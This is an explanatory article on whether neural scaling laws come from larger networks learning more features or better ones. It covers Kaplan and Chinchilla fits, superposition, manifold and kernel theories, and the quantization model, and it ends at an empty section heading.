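# Feature-learning explanations of neural scaling: do larger networks learn more features or better ones?

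## What scaling laws are and what counts as a feature

A neural scaling law is a power law that describes how a network's error on unseen data falls as it gets more parameters, more training data or more training steps. Researchers can use these laws to forecast how much a network will improve as it grows. They find the laws by fitting curves, which doesn't explain why larger networks do better. Feature-learning explanations look for the reason inside the network, in the properties of the data that it has learned to represent. Much of this work concerns language models, which predict the next piece of a text. The main dispute is whether a larger model represents more things than a smaller one or represents the same things better.

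By 2001, researchers had reported that performance follows a power law in the amount of training data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) introduced the current form of scaling laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitting curves to models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They said they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, and hoped for a theory that would underlie them as statistical mechanics underlies thermodynamics. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) revised how to divide computing power between model size and training data, and their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed one four times its size. Meanwhile, researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, had begun to catalogue what individual parts of a network respond to. *The Quantization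 Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) connected the two lines of research by deriving the power law from a model in which networks learn discrete skills.

### The power law

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 5% gives a loss of about 3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and 13.5% gives about 2. Test loss, L, is the average loss per token over text that the model did not train on.

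The size of a model, N, is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the parameters in the table that turns tokens into vectors, because the scaling trend was cleaner without them. Width is the length of the vector that represents each token as it passes between layers. In a standard transformer, the usual architecture for language models, N is roughly 12 times the number of layers times the width squared, so 48 layers of width 1,600 have about 1.5 billion parameters. At a given N, the model's shape hardly affects the loss. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of the 48-layer model. If depth grows in proportion to width, N grows as the cube of width, so doubling the width multiplies N by eight.

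With enough data and training, Kaplan and colleagues found, the loss follows

L(N) = (N_c / N)^alpha_N, with alpha_N = 0.076

where N_c is a constant that depends on how the text is cut into tokens. In short, L is proportional to N^-0.076. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^-0.076, or about 0.95, so each doubling removes about 5% of whatever loss is left. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.076) times the parameters, which is about 9,000 times as many. They fitted a similar law for dataset size, with an exponent alpha_D of 0.095, and one for the part of the loss that depends on training steps, with an exponent alpha_S of 0.76.

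A pure power law goes to zero, and the loss on real text cannot, because no predictor could know every next word. Kaplan and colleagues said that their curves would have to level off, but their models showed no sign of approaching the floor and they fitted none. Hoffmann and colleagues put one in. Their joint law covers size and data together:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^alpha + B/D^beta

Here D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the entropy of natural text, which even an ideal predictor would incur. A/N^alpha, the approximation term, is the loss added by having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^beta is the loss added by taking a finite number of training steps on a finite sample. The last two terms add up to the excess loss.

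From more than 400 training runs, Hoffmann et al. estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, alpha = 0.34 and beta = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, these values give a loss of about 1.94 nats, of which only about 0.08 comes from the model's limited size. Doubling the parameters would cut that 0.08 by a fifth and the whole loss by less than 1%. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 describes the total loss with no floor subtracted, whereas Hoffmann's 0.34 describes only the part that increasing model size can remove. Comparing a theory's predicted exponent with the data therefore requires knowing which of the two the theory predicts.

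The numbers are also less certain than their two decimal places suggest. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the law to data recovered from Hoffmann's plots and got exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 with a floor of 1.82. In tests reported in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the joint law fit the original runs well, but its predictions for held-out runs got worse as the gap in computing power between them and the fitted runs widened.

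### Features, circuits and superposition

In interpretability, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. These neurons respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron at its own orientation. As one check of their account of how curve detectors work, the researchers used it to set the weights of one by hand, and the handmade version behaved much like the trained one.

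A feature is often spread across several neurons, so researchers usually model it as a direction. The activations of a layer form a vector with one entry per neuron. If feature i has direction W_i and strength x_i, the vector is the sum of x_i W_i over all features, and projecting it onto W_i reads the feature back. This model is a working assumption with known exceptions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent findings of interpretable features whose geometry is more complicated than one direction.

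A feature is harder to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people can understand, which excludes those a network may have found before anyone else. They leaned towards the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they conceded that this is slightly circular. The definition is a bigger problem when studying scaling, because it comes close to assuming that larger networks represent features more separately.

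A circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars by combining features from earlier layers. It responds to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no car neuron, and the car feature is instead spread over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same patch.

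That arrangement is an example of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues produced it by training a tiny network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were always active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs with opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

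Sharing dimensions causes interference between features, as the pentagon shows. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31. So if one feature is present at strength 1 and the directions have unit length, each neighbour reads 0.31 when it should read 0. The other two directions read -0.81, which is harmless because the network's last step sets negative values to zero. Interference does harm only when a feature is active, so rare features can share space with little harm. Adding dimensions also helps, because although a space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles, the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Language models need this room because, as Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, they must represent over fifty thousand tokens, plus more abstract concepts,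 in a few thousand dimensions at most.

### Two meanings of "feature learning"

Theorists of deep learning use "feature learning" for any change in a network's internal representation during training. Its opposite is the lazy regime, in which the weights w move so little from their random starting values w0 that the network's output f stays close to a linear approximation:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w0) + ∇f(x; w0) · (w − w0)

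In the lazy regime, the gradient ∇f(x; w0) depends on the input x and the starting weights w0, and training doesn't change it. Its entries act as fixed features, and training only determines how much each one counts. In the rich regime, the gradient changes during training, and so does the network's measure of which inputs are similar. This definition doesn't require the new representation to be interpretable. The term *rich* is rather uninformative, because, as *Get rich quick* (2024) notes, it is usually defined simply as "not lazy". *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that a two-way split groups together quite different kinds of learning.

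Interpretability researchers use "feature learning" more narrowly, to mean the appearance of identifiable features and circuits. For example, a network starts training with no neurons that detect curves and ends with several. A new curve detector implies that the representation moved, but a representation can move a great deal without producing anything a person could name. This difference matters for claims about scaling. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), for instance, reports experiments in which networks whose representations move had substantially different scaling exponents from a model with fixed random features. This is evidence that movement affects the rate of improvement, but it doesn't show whether the larger networks ended up with more features, better ones, or the same ones.

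### More features, better features or a finer fit

One example shows how these candidate answers differ. Suppose a small and a large language model both read a passage of chess moves, which are rare in ordinary text.

On the view that scale brings *more features*, the small model has no feature for chess notation. It handles common properties about as well as the large model does but lacks features for rarer ones. Michaud and colleagues give the most precise version of this view. They propose that knowledge comes in indivisible units, or quanta, that networks learn in order of how often they are useful, and that larger networks learn more of them. If predicting chess moves depends on one such unit, the loss on those moves should stay flat as models grow and then fall abruptly at some size.

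*Better features* can mean cleaner ones. The small model then has a direction for chess notation, but it overlaps with others, so it also responds faintly to postcodes or sports scores. The large model has the same direction with less overlap, and the loss on chess moves declines gradually as models grow. Liu and colleagues base their account of scaling on this interference, which shrinks as width grows.

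"Better" can also mean more abstract. The small model might have one feature for chess moves in English notation and another for German notation, while the large model combines such features into one for chess moves in any notation. InceptionV1 has this kind of structure, with separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads feeding into neurons that respond to either. This example illustrates what an abstract feature is, but a single network cannot show that size produces abstraction. If larger models do learn more abstract features, the large model should have kinds of features that the small one lacks, which are broader and built through longer chains of narrower ones.

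A *finer fit* requires no new features. The small and large models represent chess notation equally well, but the large one turns it into more accurate probabilities for the next move, much as many short straight lines follow a curve more closely than a few long ones. A search for features would find the same list in both models, equally clean. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists three explanations of scaling, two of which don't require new features. One of these is based on the geometry of the data and the other on kernels, the mathematics of the lazy regime. The third, which includes the quanta model, is based on the long tail of rare things to learn. A finer fit doesn't require networks to be lazy, because features could form during training and still be the same at every size.

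These processes can occur together. In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, changing a single training setting determines whether a wider network mostly adds features or mostly represents its existing features more cleanly. The loss curve cannot be used to tell these mechanisms apart, because more than one of them produces a power law. Kaplan and colleagues made a related point by comparing their own smooth curves to economic growth, where the particular inventions behind the growth cannot be identified from the steady total.

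So the evidence has to come from inside the models, where it is hard to distinguish more features from cleaner ones. Liu and colleagues count a feature as represented if its vector is longer than one half. In their toy model the lengths cluster near 0 and 1, so the exact cut-off makes little difference. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that measures of this sort need the true list of features, which nobody has for a real network. If a search finds a chess feature in the large model but not in the small one, the small model may lack the feature, or may represent it with so much interference that the search missed it.

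## Explanations in which the features are fixed

Two theories derive the power law without assuming that some features appear only in larger networks. In one, a larger network divides the input space more finely, and in the other it fits more components of the function it has to learn. An account that relies on new features has to explain something these theories can't.

### Approximating a function on a manifold

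Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, started from a textbook problem. Take a smooth function of d variables, each between 0 and 1, and cut its domain into N small cubes with sides of length s. Filling the domain takes N = s^-d cubes, so halving s takes 2^d times as many. If the approximation is constant within each cube, it misses the function by an amount proportional to s, and the squared error is proportional to s^2, or N^(-2/d). If the approximation can slope within each cube, it misses only the function's curvature. The miss is then proportional to s^2 and the squared error to s^4, so

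L(N) is proportional to N^(-4/d)

Networks built from ReLU units, which set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged, compute functions made of linear pieces. Sharma and Kaplan conjectured that a network with N parameters can adjust about N pieces independently. The same exponent applies to a language model's excess loss, which grows as the square of the error in its predicted probabilities when that error is small.

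Raw text and images have too many dimensions for this formula, which would give an exponent of 0.004 at d = 1,000. The argument therefore relies on a data manifold, a curved surface of much lower dimension. The network maps its inputs onto this surface and keeps only the information that matters for the task. A network has to learn this map, but in this theory every network in the power-law range learns a manifold of the same dimension, and extra parameters only divide it more finely.

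Setting 4/d equal to 0.076, Kaplan's exponent for language models, gives a d of about 53. This prediction can be tested on the activations of a trained network. Sharma and Kaplan measured the distances from each activation vector in the final hidden layer to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and used the spread of the ratios between them to estimate d. On a line, the second distance is more than twice the first for half of the points. In d dimensions, the fraction is 2^-d, or about 1 in 1,000 when d is 10, because the volume around a point grows faster with distance in higher dimensions.

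The first test used artificial data. A random network, the teacher, computed a function of between 2 and 19 inputs, and student networks of various sizes learned to imitate it from unlimited examples. The measured dimension d was close to 4/alpha_N, where alpha_N is the exponent for scaling with network size. In another test, the teacher added together two functions, each with three inputs of its own. The students' activations then had about six dimensions, but the exponent matched d = 3, because a student can fit the two functions separately. So 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent, and loss can fall faster with network size when the data has a simple structure.

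In 2020, small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, also agreed well with the formula. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to dataset size, since adding examples brings the nearest training point closer to each test point. The paper's teacher and student networks followed 4/d, but the relationship was less clear on standard image datasets.

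The language-model result was weaker. In the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, Sharma and Kaplan measured a d of more than 90, whereas the formula predicts 53. This is consistent with the lower bound, but d = 90 only requires an exponent of at least 0.044, which is easy to satisfy. The measurement is also doubtful, because the method is reliable only up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimates d beyond that. Within a single passage of 1,024 tokens it gave a d of about 7, which suggests that no single dimension describes text. The predicted value of 53 is questionable too, because the theory concerns the exponent of the excess loss. Hoffmann's value for that exponent, 0.34, implies a d of about 12, which is even further from 90.

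The claim that the manifold stays the same held up fairly well in the artificial tests, where d grew by only about 10% from the smallest student to the largest. Sharma and Kaplan allowed for an exception. A manifold might be thin in some direction, like a pancake, so that only a very large network could resolve its thickness. That network would then learn something close to a new feature.

### Kernels and random features

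The second theory fixes the features outright. In a random-feature model, the features are the outputs of a network with random weights that never change, and training only decides how much each output counts. The features enter the predictions through a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs x and x' are:

K(x, x') = f_1(x) f_1(x') + f_2(x) f_2(x') + ...

where f_1, f_2 and so on are the features.

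We can see why size helps such a model by splitting the kernel into modes, which are combinations of features that are uncorrelated over the data. If the inputs lie on a circle, the modes are waves that go through one cycle around the circle, then two, then three. Each mode's strength, or eigenvalue, measures how much the mode varies over the data. Bahri and colleagues computed the strengths for random networks applied to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found that they approximately followed a power law, with the i-th largest strength proportional to i^-c for some c above 1.

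Suppose that the target function contains every mode in proportion to its strength, and that a model with P features fits roughly the P strongest. Its loss is then the total strength of the modes it has missed:

L(P) = sum of i^-c over all i > P, which is proportional to P^-(c-1)

With c = 1.5, a model with 100 features has a loss of about 0.2, and one with 400 has a loss of about 0.1. The larger model captures more modes because its larger set of random features already covered more of them before training began. A larger network capturing more components of the target is therefore not evidence of feature learning.

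The same exponent applies to dataset size, because D examples determine about D modes. The exponent also connects to the manifold argument. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of waves below a given frequency grows as that frequency to the power d. When d is large, many waves have similar strength, so strength falls slowly from one mode to the next, and c - 1 is proportional to 1/d. For smooth kernels, the two theories therefore describe the same effect, with the manifold argument using distances and this one using waves.

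Some power laws have exponents that don't depend on the data. Bahri and colleagues showed that when a network is already very wide for its dataset, its loss approaches the infinite-width value as 1/width. When a small network has plentiful data, its loss approaches the infinite-data value as 1/D, where D is the size of the dataset. They measured exponents close to 1 in both cases. Language models have much smaller exponents and train in conditions closer to those where the spectrum of the data affects the exponent.

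Maloney, Roberts and Sully modelled the limits on parameters and data together in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). They generated artificial data with a power-law spectrum and passed it through random features. The power law in the features' spectrum extended only as far as the number of features or the number of examples, whichever was smaller. This gives a reason to grow models and datasets together, but it assumes the power law in the data. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) describes how a power law carries over from data to random features, but doesn't explain why text or images should have one.

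Experiments on trained networks partly support the idea that the inputs set the exponent. In 2021, Bahri and colleagues merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader ones, and the exponent for dataset size did not visibly change. Adding noise to CIFAR-10 images strongly affected the exponent. However, they found that trained features scaled noticeably better than random ones, which a theory that assumes random features cannot explain.

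### What feature learning adds

A real network also has a kernel, called the tangent kernel. It is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output at two inputs, ∇f(x) · ∇f(x'). The kernel stays fixed in the lazy regime, where the network behaves like a random-feature model, and changes during training in the rich, or feature-learning, regime.

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, built a model that can run in either the lazy or the feature-learning regime. It starts with N random mixtures of the modes of an infinitely wide network, and one setting controls how fast the mixtures change during training. When that setting is zero, the mixtures stay fixed and the model is lazy.

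Their result depends on how hard the task is for the starting kernel. Let the mode strengths fall as k^-c again, and let the part of the target outside the first k modes fall as k^-(cb). A larger b means an easier task. Lazy training takes about k^c steps to learn mode k, so after t steps it has learned about the first t^(1/c) modes. The remaining loss is then proportional to t^-b, so the exponent for training steps, alpha_S, is b.

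A task is hard if b is below 1. Fitting the target exactly would then require infinitely large weights on the starting features, so the weights keep growing for as long as training continues. In this model the features change faster when the weights are larger, so the kernel keeps growing too, and learning speeds up. If the loss falls as t^-x, the kernel grows as t^(1-x), and t steps accomplish as much as t^(2-x) lazy steps. Putting that into the lazy law gives x = b(2 - x), so the new exponent is

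x = 2b / (1 + b)

This exponent is nearly twice b when b is close to 0 and equal to b when b reaches 1. On easier tasks the kernel stabilizes, and feature learning can lower the loss by a constant factor but doesn't change the exponent. Bordelon and colleagues argue that real datasets are usually hard in this sense.

The earlier example, with c = 1.5 and a target that contains every mode in proportion to its strength, is a hard task with b = 1/3. The exponents for hard tasks, and their values in this example, are as follows.

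| Resource | Lazy exponent | Feature-learning exponent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | b | 2b/(1 + b) | 0.33 rises to 0.50 |
| Parameters | cb | cb | stays at 0.50 |
| Computing power, split optimally | cb/(c + 1) | 2cb/(c(1 + b) + 2) | 0.20 rises to 0.25 |

In Bordelon and colleagues' model, the exponent for parameters never changes, on hard tasks or easy ones, because training can mix and reweight the N starting features but cannot leave the space they span. Training can therefore fit at most about N modes. Without this restriction, even a model with N = 1 could fit the target perfectly, and there would be no scaling law in N to study. The theory shows that feature learning can make networks learn faster, but not whether larger networks gain more from it, because it assumes that the number of starting features sets the limit.

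Faster learning affects how large a network should be. If computing power C is proportional to the number of parameters N times the number of steps, the best N in the example grows as C^0.4 for lazy training and as C^0.5 with feature learning. A feature-learning network needs fewer steps to reach its limit, which leaves more computing power for parameters.

The predicted exponents for training steps mostly matched the results of experiments on nonlinear networks in 2024. Networks four layers deep and 512 units wide followed the predicted law when learning both easy and hard functions on a circle, as did networks trained on an enlarged version of MNIST. Convolutional networks trained on an enlarged CIFAR-10 followed the law at first, then improved faster than predicted. Nonlinear networks may be learning features outside the span of their starting ones, which the model rules out. These experiments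 do not directly test language models, because the theory covers squared error and plain gradient descent, while language models use a different loss and adaptive optimisers.

### Redundancy in the data

Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, make the larger claim that one formula covers lazy and feature-learning networks, transformers included. In their account the excess loss falls with the number of examples n as n^-alpha_D, with

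alpha_D = 2s / (2s + 1/c)

Here c is again the rate at which mode strengths fall, and s measures how smooth the target is, meaning how much it concentrates on the strong modes. They call 1/c the redundancy of the data, so data with a flatter spectrum counts as more redundant and gives slower improvement.

The formula comes from regression with a fixed kernel and a penalty p on large weights. The penalty suppresses modes weaker than p, which adds an error of p^(2s). About p^(-1/c) modes remain, and noise in the data adds an error of roughly 1/n for each. The total is smallest when the two errors balance, at p = n^(-1/(2s + 1/c)), and substituting that into p^(2s) gives the exponent. (The preprint states its assumption as strengths falling like i^(-1/c), with c above 1, which would make the noise term infinite. The formula does follow if they fall like i^-c.)

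Redundancy alone cannot produce the small exponents of language models. Because c is above 1, alpha_D must be greater than 2s/(2s + 1). Matching Hoffmann's data exponent of 0.28 therefore requires s below about 0.2, which means a very rough target. The theory takes that roughness as given, so it leaves much of the slow improvement unexplained.

For transformers in the lazy regime, Bi and Calhoun assume that the tangent kernel has a power-law spectrum and that stopping training early works like the penalty. For feature learning, they assume that the spectrum's rate of decay stays between two fixed limits throughout training and that the kernel's total drift is bounded. The exponent must then lie between the values for those two limits. If training makes the spectrum steeper, the exponent rises, but the theory doesn't explain when or why that happens, as a theory of feature learning would have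 to. It also explains little about the effect of model size, because it gives the same exponent for any network wide enough for its data.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the data mostly change the constants in front of the power laws and do not determine the exponents. They attribute an exponent of 1/3 for training time to softmax, the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities. They derive another exponent of 1/3, for parameters, from the effects of width and depth when the two are in the best proportion. They fixed both exponents in advance, fitted only the constants, and got good agreement with the losses of two families of language models, Chinchilla and Farseer.

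The formula 4/d also gives an exponent of 1/3 when d is 12, so these fits don't distinguish between the two views. Changing the data while keeping the architecture fixed would be a better test. Bahri and colleagues did this in their noise experiment, and the result favours the explanation based on the data. However, they used image classifiers and varied the amount of training data, whereas Liu and Gore make their claim about language models.

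### Abrupt gains on single abilities

Fixed-feature theories explain how the average loss can fall smoothly, but not why a particular ability should appear suddenly. When a network divides a manifold more finely, the pieces shrink everywhere, so errors on any one kind of input should decline gradually. A kernel model can learn a single mode over a fairly narrow range of sizes, but a mode such as a wave around the whole circle affects predictions on nearly every input, and nothing in the theory ties it to one ability. Bahri and colleagues themselves noted in 2021 that GPT-3, a large language model, had shown emergent behaviour in learning tasks from a few examples.

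Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, analysed a case where individual features are learned abruptly while the total error falls smoothly. A teacher network has many features, and the i-th contributes to its output with a weight proportional to i^-q. They calculated how well the best possible learner could recover each feature from n noisy examples. The learner recovers nothing of a feature until that feature's signal passes a threshold relative to the noise, which includes the error from the features not yet learned. At the threshold, the match between the recovered feature and the true one jumps from zero. As n grows, the features become learnable one after another, strongest first.

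When q is above 1/2, the number of learnable features grows as n^(1/(2q)) and the overall error falls as n^(1/(2q) - 1). For q = 1, the error falls as n^-0.5, even though the network learns each feature abruptly. More data lets the network learn more features until it has found them all. After that, more data only makes those features more accurate, and the error falls faster, as 1/n.

Their derivation is not rigorous, but it agreed with simulations of teachers with 100 features and 200 inputs. Ordinary trained networks came close to the predicted error when their width roughly matched the number of learnable features, while wider ones overfitted. The jumps depend on the type of unit and occur for tanh, among others. This work derives the stepwise learning that Michaud and colleagues assume in their model of quanta, starting from a network that has to discover its features.

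## How learning more discrete skills produces a power law

The quantization model derives the smooth loss curve from abrupt gains on single skills. Michaud and colleagues named it after Max Planck's 1900 assumption that energy comes in discrete chunks, or quanta. In their model, a quantum might be a single fact or a procedure such as adding two numbers, and a network has either learned it or not.

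### From use frequencies to a power law

The model has three hypotheses:

1. Many prediction problems break up into separate quanta, and a network's loss depends only on which of them it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained networks learn the most useful ones first. A larger network gets further down the same list.
3. The use frequency of a quantum, meaning the share of predictions on which it helps, falls as a power of its rank in the list.

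If p_k is the use frequency of the quantum ranked k, the third hypothesis is

p_k = k^-(alpha+1) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. With alpha = 0.4, the top quantum helps on 32% of predictions, the 10th on 1.3% and the 100th on 0.05%.

Michaud and colleagues add two simplifications. Each prediction depends on at most one quantum, and learning a quantum lowers the loss on its predictions from b to a, with the same a and b for every quantum. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has excess loss only on the predictions that need one of the others:

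L(n) - a = (b - a) × (sum of p_k over all k > n)

The sum of k^-(alpha+1) beyond n is close to the area under that curve, which is n^-alpha / alpha. So

L(n) - a ≈ (b - a) / (alpha Z) × n^-alpha

With alpha = 0.4, a network that has learned 100 quanta lacks the one it needs on about 13% of predictions. At 200 quanta this falls to just under 10%, or 76% of the earlier figure. The loss curve looks smooth because each additional quantum reduces the loss only slightly.

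Using the same a and b for every quantum noticeably affects the predicted scaling curve. Suppose each quantum predicts one particular token, and a network without it can only guess that token at its overall frequency. Rarer quanta then start from a higher loss, -ln p_k, and the excess loss gains an extra term proportional to n^-alpha × ln n. Michaud and colleagues call this correction small, and it does stop mattering when n is very large. At alpha = 0.4, however, going from 100 to 200 quanta would leave 82% of the excess loss, compared with 76% when a and b are constant. A power law fitted over that range would have an exponent of about 0.28.

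### Parameters, data and training steps

To turn a law in n into a scaling law, the model needs an assumption about what each quantum costs.

To derive how loss scales with parameters, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum needs the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters then has room for about N/C quanta, so the excess loss is proportional to N^-alpha and alpha_N = alpha. At alpha = 0.4, doubling the parameters leaves 76% of the excess loss. Random variation in the number of parameters each quantum needs would average out, but a trend would change the exponent. If the quantum ranked k needs k^g parameters, the first n need about n^(1+g) in total, and alpha_N drops to alpha/(1+g).

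For data, they assume that a network learns a quantum once the training set holds a threshold number of examples that use it, tau. A set of D examples contains about D × p_k that use quantum k, so the last quantum learned is the one for which D × p_n = tau. This gives

n is proportional to (D/tau)^(1/(alpha+1))

and the excess loss is then proportional to D^(-alpha/(alpha+1)), so alpha_D = alpha/(alpha+1). At alpha = 0.4 this is 0.29. Doubling the data provides enough examples for only 1.64 times as many quanta, and 82% of the excess loss remains. Halving the excess loss takes 5.7 times the parameters or 11 times the data.

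When a network sees each example only once, the number of training steps may be the limit instead. Michaud and colleagues assume that the steps needed to learn a quantum are inversely proportional to how often it is used. Quantum n then takes n^(alpha+1) times as many steps as the first, and the exponent for steps, alpha_S, is also alpha/(alpha+1).

The model therefore predicts that alpha_D = alpha_N/(alpha_N + 1), which is always smaller than alpha_N. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted an alpha_N of 0.34 to language models, which implies an alpha_D of 0.25, close to the 0.28 they found. But when Besiroglu and colleagues redid the fit, alpha_D was slightly larger than alpha_N. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from a range of earlier studies and judged them too messy to support or contradict the model.

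The model also treats parameters and data as separate limits on how many quanta a network can learn. The tighter limit determines the loss, so a network with no capacity for more quanta gains nothing from more data. In practice, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, larger networks learn more from the same examples, and developers can use more parameters to make up for less data, or the reverse.

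### The multitask sparse parity experiment

To test whether networks can behave this way, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 separate subtasks. Each input is a string of 600 bits. One of the first 500 bits is on, and its position identifies the subtask. The other 100 bits are random. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three positions among those 100, and the answer is whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. Parity suits this test because knowing two of the three bits doesn't help predict the answer, so a network that has found only part of the set can do no better than guess.

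Subtask frequencies fell as k^-1.4, which corresponds to alpha = 0.4. The most common subtask made up about 35% of the examples and the rarest about 1 in 17,000. The dataset has separate skills with power-law frequencies by design, but it doesn't force a network to learn the skills in order of frequency, or all at once.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 ReLU units for 200,000 steps, using 20,000 fresh examples at each step. To study the effect of data, they trained a wide network on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples and recorded each run's performance when its test loss was lowest.

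The mean loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, steps and data. Loss on each individual subtask stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more frequent subtasks. The results for parameters were noisier than those for data, possibly because the random starting weights influenced which subtasks a network learned.

The exponents matched less well. At alpha = 0.4, the model predicts an alpha_S of 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45. Michaud and colleagues found that the time to learn a subtask varied as p^-0.81 instead of p^-1, so rare subtasks took less extra time than in the model. Using 0.81 in the derivation raises the predicted exponent only to 0.35. Some of the remaining gap may come from the finite number of subtasks. With 500 subtasks in total, going from 100 learned to 200 removes about half of the excess loss, whereas with infinitely many it would remove only 24%.

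Michaud and colleagues then repeated the experiment with other values of alpha. The exponent for parameters was below alpha when alpha was small and above it when alpha was large, perhaps because a network's size affects both how much it can hold and how well it trains. For small alpha, the exponent for data was well above the prediction. They suspect this is because they measured the loss at its lowest point, before the network had learned some of the subtasks. When they also counted the subtasks learned later, the total grew with D about as predicted. The experiment is therefore good evidence that abrupt gains on many subtasks can add up to a smooth power law, but weaker evidence for the formulas that connect the power law's exponent to alpha.

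### One example or many

An older model, in Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), gives the same data-scaling exponent with a threshold of one example. Each example consists of one feature that determines its label, and the learner is a lookup table that labels a feature correctly if that feature occurred at least once in training. After D examples, the chance that a feature with frequency p has not yet occurred is (1 - p)^D, or about e^(-Dp). Features much more common than 1 in D have almost certainly occurred, and much rarer ones almost certainly haven't. This is the same cut-off as in the quantization model with tau = 1, so the error falls as D^(-alpha/(alpha+1)). A higher threshold slows learning but doesn't change the exponent.

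The threshold tau, the number of examples needed to learn a feature, affects how much learning curves vary by chance. If tau is 1, a feature expected to appear once in a training set is missing from 37% of such sets. The learning curve from a single run is therefore jagged, and the power law appears only in the average over many runs. If tau is 100, the number of examples of a feature near the threshold usually stays within about 10% of its expected value, so learning curves from different runs are similar.

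Hutter also tried the model on real text, the first 20,469 words of a book from the Calgary Corpus, a collection of files for testing compression programs. Word frequencies and the learning curve for a word-classification task both followed power laws at first. The rarest words deviated from this pattern, and the learning curve then did too. Likewise, the scaling law in the quantization model can continue only while the frequencies of the skills follow a power law.

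A network may need many examples of a skill because it has to discover a rule, while a lookup table only has to store an answer. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) shows how a threshold in the number of examples arises for artificial data built from nested rules. The network finds the rules through correlations in the data. With few examples, sampling noise hides these correlations, but past a certain number the noise is small enough for the network to tell the rules apart. Deep convolutional networks trained on this data had S-shaped learning curves, with the transition at the predicted number of examples.

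### Why the power law cannot separate quanta from kernel modes

The sum over unlearned quanta has the same form as the loss of a kernel model with fixed features, which is the sum of i^-c over the modes the model has not learned. The two sums are identical when c = alpha + 1.

The other exponents mostly agree as well. The table assumes that the target contains every mode in proportion to its strength.

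| Resource | Quanta | Fixed kernel modes | Exponent at alpha = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | alpha | alpha | 0.40 |
| Training steps | alpha/(alpha+1) | alpha/(alpha+1) | 0.29 |
| Training examples | alpha/(alpha+1) | alpha, or alpha/(alpha+1) with noisy data | 0.29 for quanta; 0.40 or 0.29 for modes |
| Computing power, split optimally | alpha/(alpha+2) | alpha/(alpha+2) | 0.17 |

The quanta entry for computing power comes from *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024). The paper showed that the best split of computing power between network size and training steps gives a network just enough steps to learn the last skill it has room for. A network with room for n skills needs about n^(alpha+1) steps, so training it takes computing power proportional to n^(alpha+2), while its loss is proportional to n^-alpha.

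The data exponent alpha_D distinguishes kernel models from quanta only when the data have no noise. In that case a kernel model has alpha_D = alpha_N, unlike quanta. For noisy data, Bi and Calhoun's formula is alpha_D = 2s/(2s + 1/c). With the same s and c, a model limited to the P strongest modes has an error proportional to P^(-2sc), so alpha_N = 2sc. Substituting this into the formula gives alpha_D = alpha_N/(alpha_N + 1), the same relation as for quanta.

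So evidence for quanta has to come from finer measurements than the average loss. A quantum affects only the predictions that use it, whereas a typical kernel mode affects predictions on nearly every input.

### How steps can arise during training

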